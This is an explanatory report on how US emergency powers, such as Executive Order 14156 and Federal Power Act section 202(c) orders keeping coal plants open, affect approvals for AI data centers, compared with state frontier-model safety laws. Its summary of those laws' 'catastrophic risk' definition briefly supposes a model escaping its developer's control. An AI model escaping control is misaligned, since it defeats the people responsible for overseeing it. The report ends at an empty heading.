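# Emergency powers for building AI infrastructure and their effect on safety oversight

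## Who normally approves an AI data center, and who checks the model

Emergency powers let government officials respond to wars, disasters and other crises faster, or with fewer approvals, than the law usually allows. Since January 2025, the United States government has applied several of them to AI infrastructure, meaning the data centers where companies train and run AI systems and the power plants, transmission lines and pipelines that supply them. On January 20, 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14156, which declared a national energy emergency. In an early use of the declaration, the Energy Department cited it when ordering aging power plants to keep running past their closing dates, partly on the ground that AI had raised demand (Farah, 2025, *Litigators build toolkit to fight AI data centers*).

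People who disagree about whether emergency powers weaken public control of AI are often thinking of different controls. Site oversight means the checks on a physical project, such as zoning, pollution permits, environmental review and utility regulation. Model oversight means the checks on an AI system and its developer, such as safety testing, incident reports, audits and security rules. Different officials handle the two under different statutes, and most emergency powers affect only site oversight.

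### Why electricity sets the pace

A data center is a building, or a campus of buildings, full of computer servers and the equipment that cools them. Industry analysts call one "hyperscale" if it has at least 5,000 servers and 10,000 square feet, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Center Energy Infrastructure* (2025), a guide to permits for members of Congress. AI campuses are far larger. Project Bolt, proposed in Pennsylvania, could put 18 buildings on 700 acres and cost $15 billion.

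A frontier-scale data center is one large enough to train a frontier model, one of the most capable AI systems of its time. These data centers now draw from a few hundred megawatts to more than a gigawatt. One that draws a gigawatt all year uses about 8.8 terawatt-hours, a twentieth of what all American data centers used in 2023. The Three Mile Island reactor that Constellation Energy plans to restart for Microsoft would supply about 800 megawatts, less than a one-gigawatt data center needs.

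Developers can usually build data centers faster than anyone can build the power plants to supply them, so the Congressional Research Service thinks electricity may be the main physical limit on where and how fast the industry grows. In the Pennsylvania territory of one utility, PPL, developers had expressed interest in more than 60 gigawatts of projects, with 13 gigawatts in advanced planning. If all 13 were built, PPL expected to be 6 gigawatts short within five or six years. These are forecasts, and the Congressional Research Service also notes that the industry had so far found the power it needed and that demand may not reach the higher projections.

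Suitable land is scarce because a campus needs hundreds of acres near a strong transmission line, and often near water and a gas pipeline too. Andy Bockis, a lawyer for data center developers, told Farah that some clients think all the good locations were taken years ago. Developers can get around a slow grid connection by generating power on site. Plans for the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, included 360 megawatts of on-site gas turbines, and plans for the Homer City project in Pennsylvania included 4.5 gigawatts. Some developers say this is quicker because they avoid the approvals that a utility needs for its own plants. But they then need other permits, above all for air pollution.

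### The ordinary approvals, in order

No single license covers an AI data center, and no federal permit applies to every data center. The steps below are in their usual order, though developers pursue several at once.

**Local zoning.** A county board or city council decides whether a data center may be built on the land, often through a rezoning or a special-use permit. Its members can ask about noise, building height, traffic, distance from homes, and water use, though they do not always get an answer about water. Opponents of Project Marvel, a 700-acre proposal near Birmingham, Alabama, petitioned to protect a rare fish in a nearby creek. At the time, nobody knew how much water the campus would use, although the developers had requested about 2 million gallons a day. Jean Su of the Center for Biological Diversity told Farah that local governments should be able to demand fuller disclosure.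 Bockis replied that developers often do not have the details yet, because they are waiting on one approval before they can settle the next.

**State air and water permits.** The Clean Air Act is a federal law that state agencies mostly administer. Under its New Source Review program, a developer whose generators could emit more than set amounts needs a permit before construction. Larger sources also need a Title V operating permit, which lasts up to five years. Most data centers have only backup diesel engines and face a lighter review or none. Virginia, for example, had over 660 data centers in November 2025 and 184 New Source Review permits for them. A campus with hundreds of megawatts of gas turbines normally needs the same permits as a power plant. A developer who discharges cooling water or stormwater into a river needs a Clean Water Act permit, usually also from the state.

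Each state has a utility commission that regulates its electric utilities. If a utility must build a power plant or transmission line to serve the data center, the commissioners can ask whether customers need it, what it will cost, and whether households will pay for it. Under the Federal Power Act, states make most decisions about where plants and lines go. They can also set terms for large customers. A 2025 Texas law requires data centers to take part in programs to cut demand and to be disconnected first in a shortage.

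Before a new power plant connects to the transmission system, the grid operator studies whether it would endanger reliability and what upgrades it would need. A large electricity consumer, such as a data center, goes through a similar study, but the federal government has not standardized it. In October 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the independent agency that regulates interstate transmission, to write a rule that would speed up large consumers' connections. Mark Christie, a former FERC chair, called the proposal the largest expansion of federal power over state energy matters in 25 years and said FERC had no statutory authority for it. Even if FERC had that authority, local governments would still decide land-use approval.

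**Federal permits.** These depend on what the developer builds and where:

- a new or restarted nuclear reactor needs a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission;
- a private hydropower dam, or an interstate gas pipeline, needs approval from FERC;
- filling a wetland or stream needs a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers (in Michigan and New Jersey the state issues some of these);
- building on federal land needs the consent of the agency that manages it.

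A campus on dry private land that buys power from the local utility may need none of them.

The National Environmental Policy Act of 1970 (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study environmental effects before they act or approve a project. The requirement applies to federal decisions, which can include issuing a permit, leasing land or providing substantial money. A project's size alone does not trigger it, and neither does a state air permit, even though the standards behind the permit are federal. An agency that expects significant effects writes a long study called an environmental impact statement; if it is unsure, it starts with a shorter environmental assessment. It can skip both if the action fits a categorical exclusion, a class of actions that the agency has already found to need neither. In some cases, an emergency procedure or an act of Congress sets the usual study aside. NEPA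 does not stop officials from approving a project with serious environmental effects once they have studied those effects properly.

If the only federal decision is a permit for one stream crossing, the Corps may limit its review to the crossing and the parts of the project it controls, rather than study the whole campus. Many crossings qualify for a nationwide permit, which the Corps has reviewed in advance for a class of work.

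**Congress's control of federal spending.** The Constitution forbids spending federal money without an appropriation by Congress. A company that builds with private capital does not need one. If the developer wants a federal grant or loan, Congress must have provided the funds, and it can attach conditions on almost any subject, including AI safety.

### Who checks the model

AI model oversight in the United States comes mainly from three state laws, and as of December 2026 only California's is in force. Governor Gavin Newsom signed that law, SB 53, on September 29, 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls SB 53 the first frontier AI safety law in the country. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on January 1, 2027.

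The three laws share their main definitions. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. A gigawatt campus with half a million chips, each sustaining 10^15 operations a second, would pass that threshold in a little over two days. The heavier duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The laws address "catastrophic risk", the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers three ways this could happen: the model helps someone make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

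The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large developer to write and publish a safety framework describing how it tests for catastrophic risk, responds to the results, and protects its model weights (the numbers that training produces) from theft. When the developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must also send the state a summary of the risks from models it uses internally, normally every three months. Developers must report a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control that injures someone, within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Employees who work on these risks have whistleblower protection. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 percent of a covered company's annual revenue.

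New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, with changes that brought it closer to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. It sets a maximum penalty of $3 million for each repeat violation, while California's limit stays at $1 million. It also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services.

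Illinois went further on verification. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, developers must report incidents within 72 hours and file disclosures starting in January 2027. The main new requirement, a yearly audit by an outside firm with no financial interest in the developer, begins on January 1, 2028, along with the duty to publish a framework. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor can see unredacted documents and must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the statute and its own framework. An auditor could therefore find full compliance at a company whose framework tolerates a good deal of risk. None of the three laws requires a developer to obtain safety approval before it trains or releases a model.

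Congress has passed no equivalent. In September 2026, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Later that month, *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (News From The States, 2026) described a weak measure on electricity costs as the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the midterm elections.

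Federal oversight of AI models is formally voluntary. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI generally) (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The signatories have since agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31 and have set January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Some developers also give federal agencies access to models before release.

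### One campus on two kinds of land

Suppose a company plans a privately funded one-gigawatt campus with grid power, some gas turbines of its own and diesel backup. It could either buy farmland for the site or lease land from a federal agency.

| Who decides | On private land | On federal land | What they may ask about |
|---|---|---|---|
| County or city | Must approve the land use | Usually has no zoning power | Noise, height, traffic, water supply |
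| State air agency | Must approve | Must approve | Turbines, engines, running hours, emissions |
| State water agency | If the campus discharges to surface water | Same | Volume, heat and content of discharges |
| Utility commission | If the utility must build or needs special terms | Same, where the state regulates the supplier | Need, cost, who pays |
| Grid operator or utility | Must agree to connect | Must agree to connect | Size and behavior of the load, upgrades |
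| Army Corps | If the builder fills wetlands or streams | Same | Damage to waters, alternatives |
| FERC | If the campus needs a new interstate gas pipeline | Same | Need for the pipeline, its route |
| Land-managing agency | No role | Must grant a lease or right-of-way | Fit with the land's purpose, rent, environmental effects, lease terms |
| Congress | No vote on the project | No separate vote if existing law allows the lease | Terms it sets in law |

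A data center campus on federal land needs a federal agency's consent instead of a county vote. Because that consent is a federal decision, it normally requires a study of the campus under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA). A campus on private land may need no NEPA study, or only one tied to a wetland or pipeline.

No ordinary permit in either column depends on what model the company will train. Each agency can ask only about what its statute covers, so an air regulator can demand the emission rate of every turbine but has no basis for demanding a safety test of the model. The grid operator comes closest, because its engineers care how sharply the load rises and falls, which depends partly on whether the machines are training a model or answering users, but the figure they need is in megawatts. A NEPA study is broader but still concerns the physical environment. The Supreme Court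 set that limit in 1983, in a case about restarting a reactor at Three Mile Island, when it held that regulators did not have to study the psychological harm neighbors might suffer from fear of an accident. The applicant may not even be the model's developer, since a construction or property company can obtain the permits and rent the finished halls to an AI company.

State law could limit what a county can ask about the model. California's SB 53 overrides local rules adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically regulate how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. Illinois allows only the state to regulate frontier models.

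The state laws mostly apply regardless of where a data center is built. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* concludes that they reach any developer whose models are accessible to users in the three states, which includes every major developer. A model sold in New York is covered even if its data center is in Texas. Location matters more for a model that a company doesn't release, since the New York bill applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. Developing a frontier model in New York or Illinois is also enough to require a disclosure statement, but the statement covers only names, addresses, owners and contacts, not what the model can do.

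Leasing federal land could change model oversight in one respect. SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal entity and a frontier developer, and a lease is a contract. If a frontier developer leased federal land directly and could not comply with both a term of the lease and SB 53, the conflicting part of SB 53 would not apply.

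## What makes something an emergency in law

No federal statute gives a general definition of a national emergency. In practice, one begins when the president declares it under the National Emergencies Act of 1976. The declaration only makes available emergency powers that Congress has written into other statutes, each with its own conditions. What Executive Order 14156 can do for AI infrastructure therefore depends on which powers it makes available and whether a power plant or data center meets their conditions.

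### How a declaration works

Congress passed the National Emergencies Act because declared emergencies had stayed in force long after their causes ended. In 1973 a Senate committee found that the United States had been under a declared emergency continuously since 1933, and that about 470 provisions of law gave presidents extra powers during an emergency. A president can still declare an emergency alone under the Act, but has to follow a procedure, and the emergency expires unless the president renews it.

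The procedure starts with a proclamation or executive order. Under *50 U.S.C. § 1621*, the president must send it to Congress immediately and publish it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The president must also name the provisions of law that he or other officials will use. A declaration can make 150 statutory provisions available, according to a count by the Brennan Center, a policy institute, cited in Kranz (2026), *One year of Trump’s “Energy Emergency” in Context and in Court*, a legal analysis from Harvard Law School. Many of these provisions apply only to a particular type of emergency, and agencies have added emergency provisions in their own regulations.

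Some emergency powers need no presidential declaration. The energy secretary can issue a 202(c) order, a temporary order to generate, connect or deliver electricity, after finding an emergency on the grid. As Kranz points out, a presidential declaration is neither necessary nor enough for this, although the Energy Department cited the declared energy emergency in its 2025 orders. In such cases the declaration is mostly a signal to officials of what the president wants.

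According to the U.S. Code, an emergency declared under the National Emergencies Act lapses on its anniversary unless the president publishes a renewal notice in the 90 days before. The Act doesn't limit the number of renewals. It also requires each house of Congress to meet every six months to consider a vote on ending the emergency. The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* explains that both houses appear to read this requirement as permission for a fast vote every six months if a member introduces a resolution.

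The president can end an emergency by proclamation, and Congress can end one by joint resolution. Either way, officials lose the emergency powers, but the U.S. Code protects actions already taken, proceedings still under way and rights that have "matured". A company that received a permit through an emergency procedure would therefore not lose it just because the emergency ended.

### Why Congress can rarely end one

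The National Emergencies Act of 1976 let Congress end an emergency by concurrent resolution, which needs a simple majority in each house and no presidential signature. In 1983 the Supreme Court decided *INS v. Chadha*, a deportation case in which the House of Representatives had overruled the immigration service by its own vote. The Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a bill and presenting it to the president. The Act's termination clause had the same defect, and in 1985 Congress replaced the concurrent resolution with a joint resolution, which the president can veto.

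Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, so if every member votes, a president can keep an emergency going with the support of 34 senators. Justice Neil Gorsuch has called the result "a one-way ratchet" of power from Congress to the president. Congress ended the Covid-19 emergency by joint resolution in April 2023, but President Joe Biden signed that resolution. When Democrats forced a vote on ending the energy emergency in February 2025, the Senate rejected their resolution 52 to 47, so it never reached the president.

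*Chadha* weakened this Act more than it might have weakened another, because Congress's own vote was the main check on a doubtful declaration. Legislators in 1976 considered language defining an emergency but dropped it as "overly broad". The Act also does not require the president to make findings of fact, and it does not provide for judicial review.

### What Executive Order 14156 declares

In *Executive Order 14156* (2025), Trump described the emergency as an inadequate energy supply and an unreliable grid, which he blamed on the Biden administration's policies. He gave high prices and hostile foreign powers as reasons to act at once. He also warned that the situation would soon "dramatically deteriorate" because of the energy needed "to power the next generation of technology". That phrase is the closest he came to mentioning AI, and the order does not name data centers either.

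The AI buildout was one reason for Trump's declaration, but probably not the main one. He said the problems were worst in the Northeast and on the West Coast, and blamed state and local policies there. Virginia and Texas, two of the largest data center states, are in neither region.

Most of the order instructs agencies to look for powers. They must identify and use "any lawful emergency authorities" that would speed up energy projects. The Army Corps of Engineers and other agencies had 30 days to list projects that might qualify for emergency permits in wetlands and rivers, and must update the list at least every 30 days. Agencies must do the same for emergency consultations under the Endangered Species Act. An agency that wants to use the Defense Production Act, or to take land by eminent domain, must first send the president a recommendation.

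Section 2808 of title 10, a military construction statute, is the only power the order invokes in the way the National Emergencies Act requires. Trump made it available to the Army to fix weaknesses in the military's energy supply, and had used it in 2019 to build his border wall. It lets the military build without specific approval from Congress, but only in an emergency that requires the armed forces, and only to support them. An ordinary commercial data center would not meet those conditions.

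The order's definitions narrow it further. "Energy" covers oil, gas, coal, uranium, biofuels, geothermal heat, flowing water and critical minerals, but not wind, sunlight or batteries. A data center is not an energy resource either, because it consumes electricity. A developer could therefore ask for emergency treatment of a gas plant planned next to its server halls, but not of the halls themselves or of solar panels and batteries. The order does not address oversight of AI models.

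Trump renewed the emergency in January 2026. The White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Energy* (2026) is about a page long and repeats most of the original reasons. It adds the risk of "stalling technological innovation" but sets no level of supply or price at which the emergency would end. Without another renewal, the emergency lapses on January 20, 2027.

### What the president promised AI companies

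Trump discussed AI far more directly in speech than in writing. On January 21, 2025, the day after he signed the order, he announced the Stargate data center venture with the heads of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank. In *Remarks on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Development and an Exchange With Reporters*, Trump (2025) said he would "help a lot through emergency declarations" and that companies could generate electricity at their own sites.

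Two days later, Trump told the World Economic Forum in Davos by video that the country needed to double its energy supply for AI, and that companies should build power plants beside their data centers to avoid depending on an old grid. He promised them emergency declarations so that they could start "almost immediately" instead of waiting years, and said, "I can get the approvals done myself".

The order Trump had just signed gave him no such power. It does not let him grant a state air permit or local zoning approval, though it could speed up a federal wetlands permit or a species consultation if the project needs one. He also told the Davos audience that companies could fuel the plants "with anything they want", although the order's definition of energy leaves out wind and solar. The speech is good evidence that Trump intended from the start to use emergency powers for AI, but it overstated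 what those powers allow.

### Four marks of an emergency

Because the Act does not define "emergency", one way to judge the energy emergency is to compare it with earlier ones. Kranz does this largely by asking whether the threat was sudden, whether it was short-lived, whether people widely agreed that it was an emergency, and whether the response fit the threat. These criteria describe what people usually mean by "emergency" and have no legal force.

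| Emergency | Sudden | Short | Widely agreed | Response fitted the threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 11 attacks, 2001 | Yes | No: renewed for over 20 years | Yes, at the time | Yes, at first: calling up reservists |
| H1N1 influenza, 2009 | Partly: declared six months after the first cases | Yes: lapsed after a year | Yes | Yes: waiving some rules for hospitals |
| Border wall, 2019 | No | Ended after 23 months, by a new president | No: both houses voted to end it | Doubtful: construction takes years |
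| Energy, 2025 | Mostly no | No: renewed, with no stated end | No: states are on both sides in court | Partly: more fuel and power plants, but no wind or solar |

Short duration is a weak test of whether something is an emergency. Kranz argues that emergencies have historically had a natural end, but the one declared after September 11 did not, even though few people doubted in 2001 that the attacks were an emergency. The U.S. Code lists a renewal notice for every year from 2002 to 2008, and later presidents of both parties kept renewing it. These renewals show that presidents of any party find emergency powers hard to give up.

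Suddenness distinguishes the cases better. When Trump announced the border emergency in February 2019, after Congress had refused to pay for the wall, he said "I didn't need to do this" and explained that he wanted to build faster. The energy emergency also concerns conditions that built up over years, along with a forecast. Kranz argues that a continuing rise in demand from AI would be a "new normal" rather than an emergency.

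A power shortage expected in 2030 can justify urgent construction now, because power plants take years to build, but that does not mean the president should act alone. Congress gives presidents emergency powers for situations in which there is no time to legislate, and five years is enough time to pass a law. This argument is somewhat weaker if Congress is deadlocked, although the border wall shows the danger of treating a refusal by Congress as if it were a delay.

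There is little agreement that the energy emergency is a real one, though more than there was about the border wall emergency. Both houses of Congress, including a Senate with a Republican majority, passed resolutions to end the border emergency, and Trump vetoed them in March and October 2019. The energy emergency has divided people mostly by party. Fifteen states are suing over it, and the Alaska Department of Law's *States’ Motion for Leave to File Amici Curiae Brief* (2026) lists 17 others that support the president.

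For AI infrastructure, the most useful mark of an emergency is whether the response fits the threat, because that can be checked against what the industry needs. More gas plants would help supply data centers. But a government that feared a shortage would normally want every source it could get, and Trump's administration paused new approvals for wind projects and in December 2025 halted five large ones off the East Coast. One possible defense, suggested by the order's complaint about "intermittent" supply, is that data centers run day and night while wind and solar do not. Batteries are a common solution to that problem, but the order leaves them out too, even though gas turbines were in short supply. Axios' *Future of Energy* (2026) reports that American battery installations rose 29 percent in 2025 and cites a forecast that data centers will account for 83 percent of on-site commercial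 and industrial storage built by 2030.

Timing is another problem. The Interior Department finished an environmental study for a Wyoming coal mine in 28 days under the emergency. But the extra coal will take months or years to reach a power plant, and the mine is expected to keep producing until 2039.

### What judges have been willing to review

Judges have mostly declined to decide whether an emergency exists, but they have been much more willing to decide whether a statute allows the president's or an agency's response.

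The best-known case is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). President Harry Truman had already declared a national emergency during the Korean War when steelworkers prepared to strike. He ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills. The Supreme Court ruled against him, 6 to 3. No statute authorized the seizure, and Congress had considered and rejected such a power in 1947. Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the president acts against Congress's will. He suspected that the framers left a general emergency power out of the Constitution because they thought "emergency powers would tend to kindle emergencies".

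Truman relied on the president's inherent authority. Trump's agencies have so far relied on statutes for their energy actions, which puts them in a stronger position than Truman was in, if the statutes cover what they are doing.

The border wall cases show that courts can refuse to review an emergency declaration but still review what the government does under it. In *Center for Biological Diversity v. Trump* (2020), a federal judge in Washington, D.C., refused to review the declaration because Congress had given judges "no guidance" on what counts as an emergency and any standard would involve policy choices. The judge let other parts of the case continue. Later that year the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled that section 2808 did not authorize the wall, since the wall was neither military construction nor necessary to support the troops. That ruling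 is a bad precedent for anyone who hopes to use section 2808 for commercial power plants. It did little to stop the wall, because the Supreme Court allowed construction to continue during the litigation and Biden ended the emergency before the justices could hear the appeals.

In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, importers challenged tariffs that Trump had imposed under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law that lets presidents restrict foreign transactions during a declared emergency. According to Kranz, several justices stressed at the November 2025 hearing that the law's list of economic tools does not include tariffs, but showed less interest in whether the emergency was real. On February 20, 2026, the Court ruled that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. Axios reported that the White House announced new global tariffs under a different statute the same day. Biden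 had lost in a similar way in 2023, when the Court accepted that Covid-19 was an emergency but held that a power to "waive or modify" student loan rules did not cover canceling the debt of millions of people.

Energy cases have begun to follow the same course. On September 11, 2026, a federal court ruled that the Energy Department had exceeded its authority by forcing a Michigan coal plant to stay open (PBS News, *Federal court rejects Trump administration order keeping Michigan coal plant open*, 2026). But a month earlier, an appeals court had rejected a broader challenge to Trump's energy orders by young climate activists (Clark, *Appeals court rejects youth-led challenge of Trump energy orders*, 2026).

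*Washington v. Trump* falls between a challenge to the declaration and a challenge to a single permit. Fifteen states, led by Washington, sued in federal court in Seattle on May 9, 2025. According to *State of Washington v. Trump* (Shuchart, Petrillo and Opheim, 2025), the states allege that the order tells agencies to ignore the law and their own regulations by rushing whole categories of projects through emergency procedures. The states are now suing the president, the Army Corps of Engineers, the Interior Department and the Advisory Council on Historic Preservation. They claim that the order exceeds the president's authority and, according to Climate Case Chart's *Washington v. Trump*, that the agencies carried it out arbitrarily.

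In March 2026, the Justice Department asked Judge Jamal Whitehead to dismiss the case, arguing that the states' injuries were "speculative" and that the states could challenge individual permits instead. The states replied that this would force them into "judicial whack-a-mole" (Farah, 2026, *Blue states urge court not to end lawsuit against Trump energy emergency*). The 17 states supporting the government went further, arguing in the Nebraska Attorney General's *States’ Amici Brief ISO Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2026) that the energy crisis is genuine, that the president has broad discretion to declare an emergency, and that the separation of powers bars judges from reviewing that decision.

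At a hearing in October 2026, Whitehead said the case raised the wider problem of how courts should handle "a single executive directive that sets in motion hundreds of agency decisions", according to Law360's *States' Suit Over Trump Energy EO Sparks Broader Questions*. News outlets had reported no ruling on dismissal by early December.

Permit-by-permit review suits judges because they can examine a specific project and the agency's reasons for rushing it, including whether those reasons are honest. In 2019 the Supreme Court blocked a citizenship question on the census because the government's stated reason "seems to have been contrived", and opponents of an energy permit could make a similar argument by pointing to the exclusion of wind and solar. But this kind of review is slow and expensive. The states' single lawsuit took 17 months to reach an argument about whether it could go ahead,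 while an agency using emergency procedures can approve a project in a few weeks. For an AI developer, the legal risk lies much more in the particular permit or order it relies on than in the declaration.

### Two emergencies that are easy to confuse with this one

On August 26, 2026, Trump declared a separate emergency over the electrical grid. The White House's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026) relies on IEEPA, which Executive Order 14156 does not. It responds to a concern that foreign-made equipment might contain "digital backdoors" that would let another country sabotage the grid remotely. Willrich (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order Declaring a National Emergency*, explains that the energy secretary may prohibit future purchases of risky foreign equipment and set conditions on equipment already installed. The emergency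 does not relax any permit requirements, and if the secretary used it widely, it could slow AI construction by making grid equipment harder to buy.

The other comes from Umatilla, a small city in Oregon with more than 20 data center projects operating or under development, about a fifth of the state's total. Governor Tina Kotek had paused state permits for data centers. In October 2026, five of the six city councilors voted to declare a state of emergency over the pause, according to Heatmap's *A First-Of-Its-Kind State of Emergency* (2026). The city manager warned that millions of dollars in tax revenue were at risk. Other staff told the council that its reserves were healthy, though the pause could complicate a bond for a new police station.

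Umatilla declared its emergency under Oregon law, not the National Emergencies Act. Oregon expressly lets cities declare an emergency over "financial loss", while the president has no statute that describes what an emergency can be. Oregon's description is broad enough to cover a delayed police station. The declaration called on the governor to reconsider her pause and authorized the city manager to prepare legal action, but it did not lift the pause.

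## Emergency orders to power plants and data centers

The Trump administration's main emergency power over electricity is section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act. Since May 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright has used it to keep old power plants open, partly because he expects AI data centers to need the electricity. He has also used it to let grid operators move data centers onto their own backup generators when power is short.

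### What section 202(c) allows

The main wording of section 202(c) dates from 1935. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* (2026), the secretary can use the power during a war, or after determining that "an emergency exists" because of a sudden increase in demand, a shortage of electricity, power plants, transmission lines, or fuel or water for the plants, or "other causes". The secretary can then order temporary connections between facilities, and whatever generation, delivery or transmission of electricity "will best meet the emergency and serve the public interest".

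The Federal Power Commission held this power until 1977, when Congress moved it to the new Energy Department. FERC took over most of the commission's other work but cannot issue a 202(c) order. The secretary can issue one at the request of a utility or grid operator, or on his own initiative, and does not have to hold a hearing first.

Section 202(c) sets no general time limit on orders beyond the word "temporary". Since 2015, a company that follows an order has been excused from federal, state and local environmental rules that conflict with it. In exchange, Congress set a 90-day limit on orders that could cause such a conflict, and told the department to confine them to the hours when the emergency requires them and to keep environmental harm as low as practicable. The secretary can renew such an order for another 90 days whenever he finds that the emergency continues, and there is no maximum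 number of renewals.

The department took a more cautious approach in its 1981 regulations. They provide for help with an unexpected shortage, but the department explained at the time that a utility "must solve long-term problems itself". A shortage caused by years of bad planning can also count as an emergency, but the utility is then expected to arrange a lasting solution so that the department does not have to keep renewing its order.

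Electricity customers usually pay the costs of emergency orders. Section 202(c) provides no federal money, and if the companies involved cannot agree on compensation, FERC sets it. The Energy Department cannot authorize an owner to charge customers, as Kranz notes, so the owner must rely on existing market rules or file a proposal with FERC or state regulators.

### Short orders for weather, long ones for power lines

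The Congressional Research Service cites a count of 29 uses of the power before 2000, 22 of them connected with the Second World War. The department issued orders for 16 events from 2000 through 2024, mostly storms and heat waves, and for 23 events from January 2025 to October 1, 2026.

Kranz counts eight orders between 2020 and 2024. All eight responded to extreme weather, none lasted more than four days, and each followed a request from a plant owner, grid operator or transmission company. The shortest, during a Texas heat wave in September 2023, was in effect for four hours on each of two days. It allowed one coal unit and 16 gas units to exceed their pollution limits if the grid needed their power.

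Two earlier cases in Virginia lasted much longer. In one, the owner of the Potomac River coal plant in Alexandria shut it down in August 2005 after state regulators objected to its air pollution. The plant helped supply central Washington, and the city's utility regulators asked the Energy Department to restart it as a backup in case the transmission lines into the city failed. The department's orders ran from December 2005 until new lines were ready in 2007. Virginia fined the owner for exceeding an air pollution limit while following the federal order. Conflicts of this kind led Congress to pass the 2015 amendment.

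The other case was Yorktown, where two coal units could not meet a federal limit on mercury. The grid operator PJM, which covers all or part of 13 states and Washington, D.C., asked the department to keep them available until the local utility finished a transmission line across the James River. The resulting orders ran from June 16, 2017, to March 8, 2019, the longest series the Congressional Research Service found on the department's website.

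These two cases are the best precedent for keeping a plant open for more than a few days. In both, though, someone responsible for the local power supply had asked for help, and the project that would end the emergency was already under construction.

### The Campbell coal plant

In 2021 the Michigan utility Consumers Energy announced that it would close the J.H. Campbell coal plant in West Olive, 15 years before the end of its design life. The state's Public Service Commission approved the plan, as did the Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO), which runs the grid in 15 states. They found that the replacement sources would pollute less, cost less and more than make up for the lost generation. Consumers Energy scheduled the closure for May 31, 2025.

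On April 8, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14262, which told the Energy Department to identify power plants critical to the grid and use every lawful means, including section 202(c), to stop them from closing. Wright issued his first Campbell order on May 23, eight days before the plant was due to shut. He found an emergency in parts of the Midwest "due to a shortage of electric energy, a shortage of facilities" and "other causes", according to the Department of Energy's *Order Addressing Arguments Raised on Rehearing* (2025). MISO does not appear to have asked for the order, and it had identified no reliability risk when it approved the closure.

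The first order addressed peak demand in a single summer. When Wright renewed it on August 20, he said that high demand would continue into other seasons and that he expected the emergency conditions to continue "in subsequent years". He justified the renewal partly by future demand from AI, citing a department forecast of "prolific growth of data centers for the development of AI". He gave very similar reasons in November.

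Wright had evidence that supply was tight. POWER reported that MISO issued grid alerts on at least 40 of the 69 days between June 11 and August 18, 2025, including an Energy Emergency Alert on June 23. A survey by MISO and its states projected a shortfall of 1.4 gigawatts in 2027, about Campbell's capacity, growing to 8.2 gigawatts in 2030. The alerts are a better argument for an emergency order than the survey, because a shortfall two years away leaves time for ordinary planning, and the survey shows that the state regulators responsible for that planning already knew about it.

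Keeping Campbell open has been expensive, though estimates of the cost conflict. Kranz puts the net cost of the first 90 days at $53 million, or almost $600,000 a day. At the court hearing in May 2026, a lawyer for Consumers Energy put the net cost of all the orders so far at $43 million, according to Inside Climate News, while opponents gave much higher estimates. The lawyer's total is lower than Kranz's figure for the first 90 days alone, and the two are hard to reconcile unless the plant made money in some later months. *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant* (Walton, 2026) reports that by November the company said it had spent more than $300 million. At Kranz's rate, six 90-day periods would cost about $318 million.

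Consumers Energy had expected the closure to help save its customers $600 million through 2040, but it did not ask the court to strike down the order. It joined the case to protect its right to recover its costs. FERC's *Order on Complaint* (2025) had already granted the company's request to recover them through charges on MISO's grid. Midwestern households and businesses therefore pay for the plant, whether or not a data center has increased demand near them.

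Wright issued similar orders for two oil and gas units at Eddystone, Pennsylvania, on May 30, 2025, and for coal plants in Washington state, Indiana and Colorado that December. He issued another for a Florida coal plant in June 2026. Grid operators do not appear to have requested any of these orders, although PJM publicly supported the Eddystone order after Wright issued it.

In April, Tri-State and Platte River (2026), two of the companies that own Colorado's Craig coal plant, objected to the order keeping one of its units open and asked the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to review it. Their petition weakens the idea that these orders simply rescue companies from state climate policy, since some owners want to close their plants.

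### What the D.C. Circuit decided

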